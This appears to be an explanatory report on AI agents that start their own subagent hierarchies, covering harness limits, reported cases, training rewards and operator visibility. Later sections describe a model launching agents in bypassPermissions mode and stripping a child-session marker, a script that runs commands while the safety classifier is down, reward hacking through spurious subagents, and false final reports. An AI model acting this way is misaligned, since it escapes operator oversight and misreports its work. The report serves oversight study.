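# AI agents that build their own subagent hierarchies, and how to oversee them

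## What subagents are and how an agent starts one

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop until it judges the task done. The tools let it read files, run commands, search the web or send messages. Many agents now also have a tool that starts another agent, called a subagent. The subagent does part of the work and reports back, sometimes after starting subagents of its own. A single request can therefore lead to several agents working on it, possibly without a human choosing how many there are or how they divide the work. The practice is most developed in software engineering. It matters for AI safety because the people responsible for the work may see and decide less of it than they would with one agent.

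### The parts

The *model* is the trained network, which can only take in text, and often images, and produce text. The *harness* is the software around the model. It gives the model a list of its tools, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and keeps a record. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding product, is a harness for its Claude models. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, calls roughly the same layer the scaffold and argues that it increasingly determines how an agent behaves, what mistakes it makes and where it uses tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and providers charge for them. The *operator* is the person or organisation that set the agent to work and is accountable for it.

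A model's working memory is its *context window*, the text it can process at once. The request, every file the agent reads, and all command output go into it. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has a window of a million tokens. Long jobs can still fill it, and the harness then replaces the older material with a summary. The *transcript* is the full record of one agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls.

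The *permission mode* determines which actions an agent may take without approval. In Claude Code's most cautious settings, the harness stops and waits for a person's approval before risky actions. The most permissive setting, "bypassPermissions", skips nearly all of these approval requests. An automatic mode falls between them and uses a separate model to evaluate proposed actions in the person's place.

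A *subagent* is an agent that another agent started, and it has its own instructions and context window. The agent that started it is its *parent*. The first agent and all the subagents below it form an *agent tree*.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks an agent why a web service keeps crashing. The agent finds the fault and decides to hand off the repair to a subagent. It starts the subagent with a tool call, just as it would use one to open a file. The main part of the call is a prompt, which the parent agent writes.

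This prompt matters a great deal because the subagent has not read the parent's conversation. *Subagent Delegation*, Nous Research's manual page for a harness called Hermes Agent, warns about this under the heading "Subagents Know Nothing" and gives examples of a bad prompt and a good one. The bad prompt reads "Fix the error", which the subagent can't interpret without the parent's conversation. The good one names the file and the line, quotes the error message, explains which function returns nothing when a header is missing, and adds the project's location and Python version.

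The harness now opens a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent's window in Claude Code starts with a system prompt (the standing instructions for the subagent's role), the parent's message, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It leaves out the conversation so far and the files the parent has already read. If the programmer said an hour ago that nobody should touch the payment module, but never put that in an instruction file, the subagent will learn of it only if the parent includes it in its message. Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, also skip the project's instruction files, which keeps them fast and cheap.

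The subagent then runs its own loop, normally in the background while the parent continues working. By default, it uses the parent's permission mode. If it needs permission for an action, Claude Code shows the request in the main session, labeled with the subagent's name. But the harness removes the subagent's tool for asking the user questions, so a subagent with vague instructions has to investigate or guess.

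When a subagent finishes, only its last message goes back to the parent. The files it opened and the approaches it abandoned stay in its own transcript. Claude Code scans the message before the parent sees it, because the subagent may have read a web page with planted instructions. The scan neutralizes text that imitates the harness's own messages and flags any mention of permission settings. It deletes nothing and does not judge whether the content is malicious. The parent also sees a header stating that any approval claimed in the message does not count as approval from the user.

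The parent may condense the report again when it answers the operator, as Anthropic warns in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude Code. The operator may then see only a summary of a summary, and the lost detail matters for oversight. A person can still read the subagent's transcript, but has to choose to open it. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default. OpenClaw, another harness, lets a person open a child's transcript beside the parent's conversation, as OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* explains.

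Deeper trees add more rounds. In OpenClaw, each agent receives reports only from its direct children and combines them before reporting to its parent. OpenClaw allows five levels below the main agent by default, according to *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, so a finding from the fifth level passes through four other subagents before it reaches the main agent.

Subagents start fresh, except for *forks*, which inherit the parent's whole conversation, system prompt, tools and model. Forks suit work that would need too much explaining to a fresh subagent. They also cost less than briefing one on the same material, because the provider can reuse computation it has already done on the shared text. Claude Code has let Claude start forks by default in interactive sessions since 13 August 2026, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.230 to v2.1.232 Major Updates* (2026). A fork has the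 context that a brief might leave out, but its report to the parent can still omit important details, since only its final result comes back.

### Why delegate at all

An agent usually starts a subagent to save space in its own context window. A search through a large body of code might turn up fifty files, of which three matter. If the main agent does the searching, all fifty stay in its context window for the rest of the job. A subagent can read them in its own window and send back a paragraph about the three.

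Subagents also save time by working on independent subtasks in parallel. The work then takes only as long as the slowest subtask, whereas a single agent would have to do the subtasks one after another. Anthropic gives the example of a code review in which separate subagents check style, security and test coverage at the same time.

A subagent's specialisation comes partly from its instructions and partly from limits on its tools. The instructions for a subagent that handles database changes can include pages of advice on rollbacks that would only clutter the main agent's context. A subagent that reviews documents can have tools for reading and searching but none for writing, so that it cannot alter what it reviews.

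Subagents can also save money through *model routing*, which means deciding which model, large or small, does which piece of work. Nous Research makes the economic case most bluntly. It argues that splitting a problem into well-specified parts takes the judgement of a top model, but carrying out a well-specified part usually does not, and that subagents typically use the large majority of a run's tokens. An operator who runs the subagents on a cheaper model therefore saves money on most of the tokens. The argument relies heavily on the parts being well specified, which depends on the prompt that the parent wrote.

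However, a subagent that starts fresh spends time and tokens learning the context of its task. If ten subagents return detailed reports, those reports can also fill the context window that delegation was meant to keep free. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends delegating only sizeable, independent tracks of work and warns that delegating small tasks multiplies cost and time.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (22 October 2026) advises companies to merge many of their subagents back into one main agent. In comparisons across several business deployments, a single agent with "skills" (instructions that it loads when a task calls for them) frequently produced better results than designs built on subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company found that the dozen or so specialist subagents behind its customer-facing agent slowed it down and made it hard to keep a consistent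 tone. Companies had often copied their organisation chart, with one subagent per team. Anthropic would still use subagents where a single agent's performance measurably declines as its context fills, where parallel tasks need fresh context windows that can be discarded afterwards, and where one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

Anthropic made these comparisons using its customers' systems, and they cover hierarchies that people designed in advance. They are decent evidence that using more agents does not automatically improve the work, but they provide little evidence of how well a model decides for itself, case by case, when to bring in other agents.

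### Who decides

Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and compared them along 12 dimensions. At one end of the range are fixed pipelines such as Agentless, in which program code sets each step. Aider gives its model no tools to call, and the user does all the navigating. Seven of the 13 rely mainly on a loop in which the model reasons, acts, looks at the result and picks its next action. Only a model that can choose its own actions can decide to delegate. Rombaut notes that delegation is emerging as a "first-class tool", so a model can start an agent the same way it opens a file. The agents also differ in how they route work among several models, which Rombaut considers an open question in the field.

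Claude Code is missing from his sample because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without published source. According to its documentation, Claude decides on its own when to start a subagent and how many to start. A person can save a definition of a subagent, such as a security reviewer, and Claude then delegates to it whenever a task seems to match, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes. If a person only names a subagent in a request, Claude still decides whether to delegate. Typing @ and picking the subagent from a list guarantees that it runs, but Claude still writes the prompt.

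The harnesses Claude Code and Hermes Agent differ in who chooses a subagent's model. In Claude Code, a subagent runs on its parent's model by default, but Claude can choose another when it starts the subagent, and that choice overrides the model in the subagent's saved definition. To override Claude's choice, the operator has to turn on a setting that forces one model on nearly all subagents. In Hermes Agent, the operator sets one model for all subagents, and the parent can't request a different one. An optional plugin lets the parent pick from a short menu written by the operator, with entries such as "fast" and "deep".

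### Limits, and how they moved in 2026

Claude Code's subagents could not start subagents of their own until the week of 8 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the feature in its weekly digest, with chains capped at five levels to prevent "runaway concurrent trees". The limits then changed repeatedly, according to the product's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). On 17 July, Anthropic limited each session to 200 subagents in total to stop "runaway delegation loops". On 21 July, it turned nesting off by default and allowed at most 20 subagents to run at once. Three days later, in the release that introduced Opus 5, it turned nesting back on with a default depth of three. On 7 August, it removed the 200-subagent limit so that long sessions could keep starting new agents.

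By late November, the defaults were three levels and 20 subagents running at once, with no limit on how many a session could start in total. Operators can change both numbers. Resumed subagents can push the number running past 20, because Claude Code counts them toward the limit but doesn't check it before they resume. Agents in a "dynamic workflow" follow separate limits. In these workflows, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in late May, Claude writes a script that coordinates dozens to hundreds of subagents. Since July, the default guideline has been fewer than 15 agents per workflow, but it is advisory.

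Other products set different limits. Hermes Agent runs up to ten subagents at once by default and sets no hard maximum. OpenClaw allows each agent five active children by default, and every subagent that starts others gets its own allowance. Over five levels, that would allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents at once if no other limit applied, though money or hardware would presumably run out first. By contrast, Claude Code's limit of 20 covers the whole session, however deep the tree.

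Such limits became more pressing with Opus 5, which Anthropic found delegates more readily than earlier models. For that model, Claude Code's standard system prompt now includes an instruction not to use the subagent tool unless asked, though the tool stays available. Developers who supply their own system prompt do not get this instruction, so Anthropic suggests that they write one. It also tells them not to rely on it, because an instruction "only steers Claude", whereas the harness enforces limits on depth, number and spending whatever the model does.

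## What it means to build a hierarchy without being told

A *self-built hierarchy* is an agent tree in which an agent, rather than the operator, chose the size, roles or models. Building one "without being told" covers cases where the operator switched on a feature that lets the model start agents, never thought about the matter, or forbade it.

### Five degrees

Five degrees separate these cases:

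1. The operator draws the tree. A person decides which agents there will be and what each one does, or picks a ready-made design.
2. The operator allows subagents, and the model decides when to use them and how many to start.
3. The model also designs the organisation. It invents the roles, writes the instructions for each and divides the work into phases.
4. The model starts agents by some route other than the tool that the harness provides for the purpose.
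5. Agents organise against instructions, for example by starting subagents after the operator has told them not to.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex provides a clear example of degree one. In *16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a prompt from the Codex documentation in which the user assigns work to three agents by name. The user asks browser_debugger to reproduce a fault, code_mapper to trace the code responsible, and ui_fixer to repair it. The user has defined all three in advance and can give each its own model. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, normally operates at degree two or above. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, the user supplies an objective, and Claude splits a big job into parts that run at the same time, each with its own subagent.

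Degrees two to five count as self-built. Degree two is the mildest, since the model may have chosen only the number of agents. The first three degrees measure how much of the design is left to the model rather than a person, while the last two concern permission. A higher degree therefore doesn't mean a larger tree, and a run with a hundred agents can be at degree one while a run with one forbidden subagent would be at degree five.

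Degree four would take very little. Many coding agents can run terminal commands, and a terminal command can start an agent. Willison's recipe for upgrading a batch of software packages begins with a command that launches Codex with its approval requests and sandbox (the barrier that confines it to part of the computer) switched off. An agent with access to the same terminal could run the same command. The new agent would run in a separate harness, so the limits that Claude Code places on the depth and number of its own subagents presumably wouldn't apply to it.

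Degree five, in which an agent organises against instructions, also includes ordinary cases. Claude Code's standard prompt includes a line against starting unrequested subagents. If Opus 5 ignored that line and started one to look something up, this would technically be degree five, but it would not be very alarming.

### Reported cases

According to a second-hand account by AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, a single request for a deep search led Claude Code to start about 70 subagents in four phases. The user wrote no script and defined no pipeline. Claude split the job into discovering, gathering, analysing and synthesising, decided how many agents each phase needed, and worked out how to pass the results along. This is degree three, but the run used a setting called ultracode, which a user has to switch on. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* explains that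 this setting lets Claude decide when to handle a task with a workflow, and warns that workflows can use far more tokens than a normal session. So the user never asked for 70 agents or four phases, but had agreed in advance to let Claude make such choices.

The number of agents in a run is a poor guide to how much of the hierarchy the model designed. The newsletter Build to Launch describes a still larger run, in which one research question set off 101 agents in five phases, including one that checked claims and threw out the weak ones. The run's size surprised the writer, who felt "ambushed", but its structure came from deep-research, a workflow that Anthropic ships ready to use. An agent split the question into five angles, but people at Anthropic had settled the overall plan beforehand, which puts the run close to degree one.

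A smaller example comes from the newsletter Rift Dispatch, whose writer asked Claude Fable 5, released by Anthropic in June 2026, to review a course of 31 files. Fable 5 proposed a plan in phases, asked which decisions belonged to the writer, and then worked through the lessons while keeping a log. It also started four agents in parallel to check the lessons' factual claims against official documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the writer had not asked for any checking. This is degree two, because the model decided that the work called for a tool it already had, but four agents with the same job hardly make an organisation.

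Rift Dispatch is unusual in giving figures for the whole session. Fable 5 used six subagents, carried out 137 file operations and produced 665,000 tokens of output, and the writer sent 21 messages. However, Fable 5 extracted those figures from its own transcripts and helped write the article. The article also gives two different figures for how much of the writer's daily allowance the review used, 80% and 90%. Readers can't inspect the prompts, so the central claim, that the four checkers were the model's idea, rests on the writer's account of them.

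In One Useful Thing's *what it feels like to work with mythos*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Fable 5, describes two projects but mentions subagents in only one. In that project, he asked for a map showing how far a traveller can get from various cities in a given time. Over several hours, Fable 5 launched agents to research travel times, started coding while they worked, and then launched more agents to verify the code. It collected data on more than 2,200 flights. When Mollick complained that remote places had only estimated times, it set up groups of agents that did research and tested one another's results. In the other project, Fable 5 wrote a 19-page design for a research tool called Concord and then built it, working for nine and a half hours.

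Only the map is evidence of a self-built hierarchy, since the nine and a half hours show only that the work was sustained. The map reaches degree three because Fable 5 chose the division of labour and had agents test each other. Fable 5 also seems to have routed work to another model without being told to, since Mollick believes that most of the research agents ran on Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model. The subagents' transcripts could show whether they did.

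The AI hosting company Doubleword built a harness to let a model design its own team. *The swarm that designs itself* (Bhabra) describes an orchestrator, an agent that mainly directs others, which wrote the instructions for each specialist it created. During a security audit, the orchestrator invented a persona that nobody at Doubleword had asked for, named "injection-filesystem", to look for injection (smuggling commands into a program through its input) and unsafe access to files. This too is degree three, though the invention was modest. Doubleword's brief for an audit of its own software already listed injection and unsafe file handling among four things to look for, and a persona like this only combines two items from such a list. The harness also controlled which tools each role could use, and none of the roles could change a file.

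Doubleword sells the computing that such swarms use, and its claimed savings deserve some suspicion. The swarm's audit cost about $6.70. Doubleword projected that a single agent would cost roughly $300, based on a run that covered only about 7% of the code. The two runs also used different models, Kimi K2.6 for the swarm and the more expensive Claude Opus for the single agent. The comparison covers only tokens and cost, so it doesn't establish which approach found more real flaws.

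The case closest to degree four in these accounts involves no subagents. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes giving Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and a one-line request to find the cause, then leaving the room. Fable 5 had no tool for controlling the browsers on the machine, so it made substitutes. When the operating system blocked one way of identifying a browser window, Fable 5 found another and used it to take screenshots. It edited the application's templates so that a page would press its own keyboard shortcut, and it wrote a small web server to collect measurements from the page. The fix was two lines long. Nobody had forbidden any of this. The case is the best documented of these because Willison published the full transcript. A model that can replace a missing browser tool could probably replace a missing subagent tool, but Willison's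 session gives no sign that it would try to.

None of these accounts describes a single run with all three of the behaviours that prompted concern about self-built organisations: starting subagents, handing work to cheaper models, and writing scripts to monitor the subagents. The map project comes closest, since the agent started subagents and probably handed work to cheaper models. The work log that Fable 5 kept for the course review recorded its own progress and did not monitor the subagents. A run with all three behaviours may well have happened somewhere, since current models can do each of them, but these accounts give evidence for only parts of it.

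Anecdotes like these can show that a behaviour is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is, because people write about the runs that surprise them. They are less likely to write about a session in which Fable 5 did the work alone.

### How often it happens

The best available figures come from Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents, and looked for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. A language model classified the posts and identified 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. One category, "unsanctioned delegation", covers agents that start unnecessary subagents, start more than the user allowed, or give them more authority than the user granted.

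Only 42 of the 6,623 failures (0.6%) involved unsanctioned delegation, or about one for every 3,900 posts. Another 1,017 involved agents that kept running without making progress, and 863 involved agents that broke an explicit instruction. On average across the categories, the classifier caught about two thirds of the failures that human readers found in a sample of 95 posts, and about 95% of the failures it reported were real. If those averages held for unsanctioned delegation, the true count would be nearer 60, still a small share of all failures.

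The 0.6% is a share of complaints from an unknown number of agent runs, so it doesn't show that self-built hierarchies are rare. Users who welcomed the extra agents, as Rift Dispatch's writer did, had no failure to report. The study probably counted other cases under different categories. One of its examples of an agent running without progress begins with the agent starting several others, which then use up the user's daily allowance. The posts also end in June 2026, just as Fable 5 and nested subagents in Claude Code arrived and a month before Opus 5, so they reflect little or no use of these releases.

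Mittal and colleagues warn against using their Reddit counts to judge how often failures happen. To test whether the counts reflect users' experience, they surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read short scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether anything similar had happened to them. The ranking of categories on Reddit had almost no correlation with the ranking by users' experience (a coefficient of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Respondents rated unsanctioned delegation as both relatively serious and relatively hard to notice. But only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and after statistical correction just two others, circumventing security and exposing information, stood out as more serious than the rest.

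One of the survey's scenarios shows how hard it is to tell who made the decision. A user asks for a small script to be tidied up, and the tool starts a "discovery worker" and then a "planning worker", which writes a long design document for things the user never mentioned. The user remarks that the tool had behaved differently before its last update. So the model may have chosen to delegate, or the company behind the tool may have added two compulsory steps. From the user's chair these look the same, yet the first would be a self-built hierarchy and the second would not. (A language model wrote the scenario from real posts, so the details are composites.)

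### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, to run what it calls an agent swarm. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the model can direct up to 100 subagents through as many as 1,500 steps, without predefined roles or hand-made workflows. The company's technical report, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains how the model was trained to do this.

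The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The orchestrator has the usual tools for searching the web, browsing and running code, plus two for managing subagents. It uses create_subagent to create a subagent with a name and system prompt that it writes itself, and assign_task to give a named subagent a description of a job. It can assign several tasks at once.

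Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from an earlier point in training, and their answers are treated as part of the orchestrator's environment, much like search results. Moonshot AI did this because a group's final score is a poor guide to how well each member did. The final answer can be right even though a subagent made a mistake, or wrong even though a subagent did good work. With the subagents frozen, training only has to credit or blame the orchestrator's decisions. To save computing, the team started with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

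The orchestrator's score has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 \cdot r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 \cdot r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the whole task turned out. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. Moonshot AI added it to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns whether delegation would have helped. But a model rewarded for starting subagents may start them just for the reward. The report calls this spurious parallelism, and the middle term, r_finish, counters it by rewarding subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only r_perf counts.

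*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of such methods, explains why the bonus has to be temporary. Early on, an orchestrator needs the bonus because it gets no signal about how to use subagents well if it never starts one. Later, the same bonus would teach it to start subagents it doesn't need. The review also notes that Moonshot AI has not disclosed enough about its data and training settings for outsiders to reproduce the result.

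Moonshot AI also changed how it counted time. Instead of adding up every step that every agent took, it counted *critical steps*. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents. The stage costs the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in the group:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

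Suppose the orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The agents take 53 steps in total, but the stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31, because only the longest-running subagent is added to the orchestrator's step. If the orchestrator splits the longest job evenly between two subagents, the count falls to 1 + 15 = 16. Adding ten more subagents of 15 steps each would leave the count at 16, although the agents would take 150 more steps.

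The measure rewards a sensible division of labour, as Moonshot AI intended. Unnecessary subagents don't raise the score, but they don't lower it either unless one of them is the slowest. A model trained this way learns that waiting lowers its score while extra parallel computing barely affects it, even though someone has to pay for the additional tokens.

The training tasks also favored parallel work. Many involved searching many independent sources, reading long collections of documents or downloading files in bulk, and an agent working alone would struggle to finish them within the step limit. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel, but accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training.

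On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. Moonshot AI presents this as a gain of 17.8 points, but much of the gain comes from not running out of context. A single agent that discarded its history whenever its context window filled up scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The swarm also reached a given level of quality there in a third to less than a quarter of the time the single agent took. On Moonshot AI's internal test, the swarm beat the single agent by 16.7 points, but the company had designed those tasks to suit parallel work.

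### Training the whole tree

Kimi K2.5's tree has only one level of subagents, and its training does not update them. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) removes both restrictions. Every agent in the tree is a copy of the same model and can start more copies, down to a set depth. Training updates the model on what happened at every level, so it learns both to delegate tasks and to carry them out.

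An agent in this system writes short Python programs, and starts a subagent by calling a function named launch_subagent. It can start several at once, wait for one before briefing the next, or store their answers and combine them. Each agent receives its own reward:

$$R = s + \lambda \cdot (\text{average success of its direct subagents})$$

Here s, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's success at its own task, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. With λ at 0.4, an agent that solves its task with two subagents, one of which fails, gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. When a subtask can't be checked exactly, another language model judges it. Subagents can greatly outnumber the agent at the top, so the training method gives each level of the tree the same total weight to keep the deepest levels from dominating what the model learns.

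The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks. TextCraft-Synth is an artificial crafting game in which making one item requires making others first. Oolong-Real consists of questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive consists of research questions that take many web searches to answer. The times below compare the two kinds of agent on tasks where both had at least some success.

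| Benchmark | Levels of subagents allowed in training | Single agent | Recursive agent | Recursive agent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 6 | 20% solved | 88% solved | 2.5 times faster |
| Oolong-Real | 2 | average score 0.20 | average score 0.32 | 14 times slower |
| DeepDive | 4 | 24% solved | 40% solved | 18 times slower |

Delegation was slower on DeepDive and Oolong-Real for different reasons. In DeepDive's questions, each search depends on the one before, so subagents mostly had to wait for each other, and only 1.6% of the delegations ran at the same time. On Oolong-Real, the single agent was quick because it had learned to search the text for keywords instead of reading it. In both cases, delegation improved the answers by doing far more work. On DeepDive, the recursive agents took about 121 steps on questions that the single agents solved in five.

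During training on TextCraft-Synth, subagent trees could go no deeper than six levels. When the researchers raised the limit to 12 for the final tests, the model used up to ten levels on hard problems. It had learned a general habit of dividing work that extended beyond the depths it had practised. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will keep to the kind of tree its developer trained it on, unless the harness enforces a limit.

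Gandhi and colleagues base the bonus on the *share* of subagents that succeed. When they rewarded the *number* that succeeded in a separate experiment, the model began launching many subagents on easy, pointless subtasks to collect the bonus. The number of agents and the time per training step grew uncontrollably, and after about 40 steps the success rate on the actual task collapsed. Training stayed stable with the original bonus.

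Like Moonshot AI, other developers deliberately encourage models to work in parallel. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes ParaManager, a small model whose reward depends partly on the number of calls it makes in a single round.

Finished products show some of the same excess. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined how Claude Code and Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's coding harness, manage subagents on long programming jobs. One job was to rebuild a program that highlights log files. Kimi Code assigned 17 subagents to investigate the program's behaviour and none to write it. Claude Code began building while a workflow investigated ten areas and added critics, but the deadline cut off the subagents that were still investigating before they could report. These runs resemble the spurious parallelism that Moonshot AI tried to train away, but they may have a different cause,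 since a model never rewarded for delegating could also misjudge how long an investigation will take.

### Whether a trained habit can be spontaneous

It may seem wrong to call a hierarchy spontaneous if developers rewarded the model for starting subagents. Kimi K2.5 strongly supports this view. Moonshot AI needed a bonus for starting subagents because the orchestrator tended to work alone without one. It also chose tasks that a lone agent could hardly finish. In the test settings it published, the description of the assign_task tool states that the model can "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible". The most striking example in the report was also prompted. Kimi K2.5 analysed 24 hours of computer game video by starting 32 subagents, one for each file, and later nine more to cut clips. Its reasoning in the transcript cites a project instruction file, AGENTS.md, as saying that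 it should use parallel subagents for large videos.

There is also a good case for the opposite answer. Training gave Kimi K2.5 a general tendency to delegate, but nobody at Moonshot AI decided how many agents it should start for a particular question or what to call them. By the end of training the bonus had gone, so delegation was rewarded only if it produced better results within the limit on critical steps. Some models also delegate without any such bonus. For TextCraft-Synth, Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero because the model they started from, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, could already solve a few tasks by calling copies of itself before their training. It did have the launch_subagent function, and it had learned from a great deal of human writing, in which people often divide up work.

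Both answers can be right because they concern different things. "Spontaneous" concerns where a behaviour comes from, and there the sceptics have the stronger case, at least for Kimi K2.5. "Unprompted" means that the operator didn't ask for the behaviour on a given occasion, so even a thoroughly trained habit can be unprompted. "Unprompted" is the more useful word for oversight, because an operator who never mentioned subagents and gets 70 of them has the same bill to pay and the same work to check, however the model learned to create them.

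The origin of the behaviour still matters because it affects who can fix a problem. A developer who rewarded a habit can reward it less, while an operator can only restrict it from outside. The origin also limits what the behaviour reveals about the model. A reward for finishing quickly would lead an agent to assemble a team unasked, so the team is not by itself evidence that the agent wants helpers or influence. Kimi K2.5's training included a documented reward of this kind.

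Less is documented about Claude's training. Gandhi and colleagues compared their method with earlier systems, and they entered question marks for Claude Code and Codex under both reinforcement learning and joint training of parents and subagents. Fable 5 may therefore have used four fact-checkers because it was rewarded for delegating, because it was rewarded for accurate work, or because it picked up the practice from how people write about checking facts, and the newsletter's account is consistent with all three.

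## What operators can no longer see

If one request leads to 70 subagents, the operator is accountable for the work of all 70. Checking that work means answering five questions:

1. Which agents exist?
2. Who started each of them?
3. What instructions did each receive?
4. What may each of them do?
5. What did each do, and how much did it spend?

An operator has full *visibility* when all five questions have answers. With a single agent, the first two are trivial, and the operator can find the rest in the agent's transcript and settings. In an agent tree, the operator needs all five answers for every subagent. The answers are also more useful while the agents are running, because the operator can still stop them instead of only cleaning up months later.

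An operator may be unable to answer a question because no log recorded the answer, because the relevant records are scattered and nothing links them, or because nobody has read them. These problems need different remedies. For instance, more logging won't help an operator who already has more logs than anyone can read.

| Question | Where the answer normally is | How the operator can lose it |
|---|---|---|
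| Which agents exist? | The harness's list of subagents | A script starts an agent outside the harness |
| Who started each? | The parent's tool call | The new agent's log doesn't name its parent |
| What instructions did each receive? | The start of the subagent's transcript | The harness deletes the transcript or never saves it |
| What may each do? | The settings at launch | A parent launches an agent with different settings |
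| What did each do and spend? | The transcript and the token count | The operator reads only the final report |

### A tree of 1,365 agents

Suppose that every agent starts four subagents, down to five levels below the first agent. The number of agents is then

$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 = 1{,}365$$

An operator who reads only the first agent's transcript has seen one of 1,365 transcripts, or less than 0.1%. Three quarters of the agents are on the lowest level, where they do the work themselves.

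The first agent may not know much more than the operator. *OrganAIze* (akashchekka, 2026) describes an experimental harness from a Microsoft employee in which the model receives only a goal and decides how many specialists to create and what each should do. The harness cuts each subagent's result to 3,000 characters, roughly 500 words, before the parent agent sees it.

With four subagents, the first agent would see at most 12,000 characters of their work. Each agent lower down can also receive 12,000 characters from its own subagents but pass on only 3,000. The 1,024 agents on the lowest level could together send up about three million characters. If they shared the first agent's 12,000 characters equally, each would get about 12, enough for a word or two.

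By default, OrganAIze would not build such a tree, because it stops at 20 agents and four levels. Other harnesses also cut less of a subagent's output. Claude Code, for example, returns a subagent's whole last message. But some loss is unavoidable in any harness, because agents delegate largely to keep material out of the parent's context window.

Summaries lose information less predictably than a fixed cut, because each agent chooses what to leave out. Suppose an agent on the lowest level deletes a file it should have kept. The operator hears of it only if that agent and the five above it all mention the deletion. If each of the six has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the operator finds out 53% of the time.

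Some reports are also false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives a rough idea of how many. During training on one set of tasks, an automated classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes because the model's final account of its work clearly contradicted what it had done. At that rate, two or three of the 1,364 subagents would send up a plainly false report, though the real number could be higher or lower because training tasks may differ from the jobs that parents give subagents. The operator would struggle to pick out the false reports without opening the transcripts.

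### Agents outside the record

When a session ends, OrganAIze saves the settings, the time taken, the number of tokens each agent used, and the agent tree, which shows an operator which agents existed and who started them. In akashchekka's example, a report on quantum computing took five agents and 30,463 tokens, and the first agent used 86% of the tokens. akashchekka calls the saved record a "complete audit trail", but as described, it leaves out the instructions the first agent wrote for its specialists and the specialists' messages and tool calls. All the agents run in the memory of a single program, so these presumably disappear when the program ends.

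When all the agents run in one program, stopping it stops them all. In other harnesses, a subagent may be a separate process that can keep running after its parent stops. If the parent crashes or hits a deadline while the subagent is working, the subagent becomes *orphaned*: it keeps running and spending money, but no agent is waiting for its report. The operator sees that the main session has ended and may assume that all the work has ended too.

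An agent can also start a process that its harness doesn't manage. The harness records the terminal command, but what the operator can learn afterwards depends on what the command started. Another harness will probably keep its own log, but a short script that sends requests directly to a model provider may keep none. The only other trace might then be a charge on the provider's bill.

Anthropic monitors how its models behave in internal use. In fewer than 0.001% of the responses it checked, Fable 5.1 wrote scripts to launch agents in "bypassPermissions" mode and planned to run them. In one case, while debugging new tools for Google Calendar, it tried to start a new Claude Code session from the terminal with a command that first removed three environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to any program it starts. Judging by its name, one of these, CLAUDE_CODE_CHILD_SESSION,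 marks a session as the child of another, so the new agent would have started without that marker. Claude Code's automatic mode blocked the command, and Fable 5.1 may only have wanted a clean session for its test.

This is an attempt at degree four, starting agents without the harness's own tool. Anthropic concluded that in such cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. That is reassuring, but an agent with no recorded parent is equally hard to trace whatever the reason it was started.

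In another case, the classifier that evaluates commands in automatic mode was down. A near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script that ran any command added to a certain text file, and saved the method as a skill for future outages. An agent using that skill might leave a log that shows only edits to a text file. A reader would have to know about the script to realise that each edit was a command.

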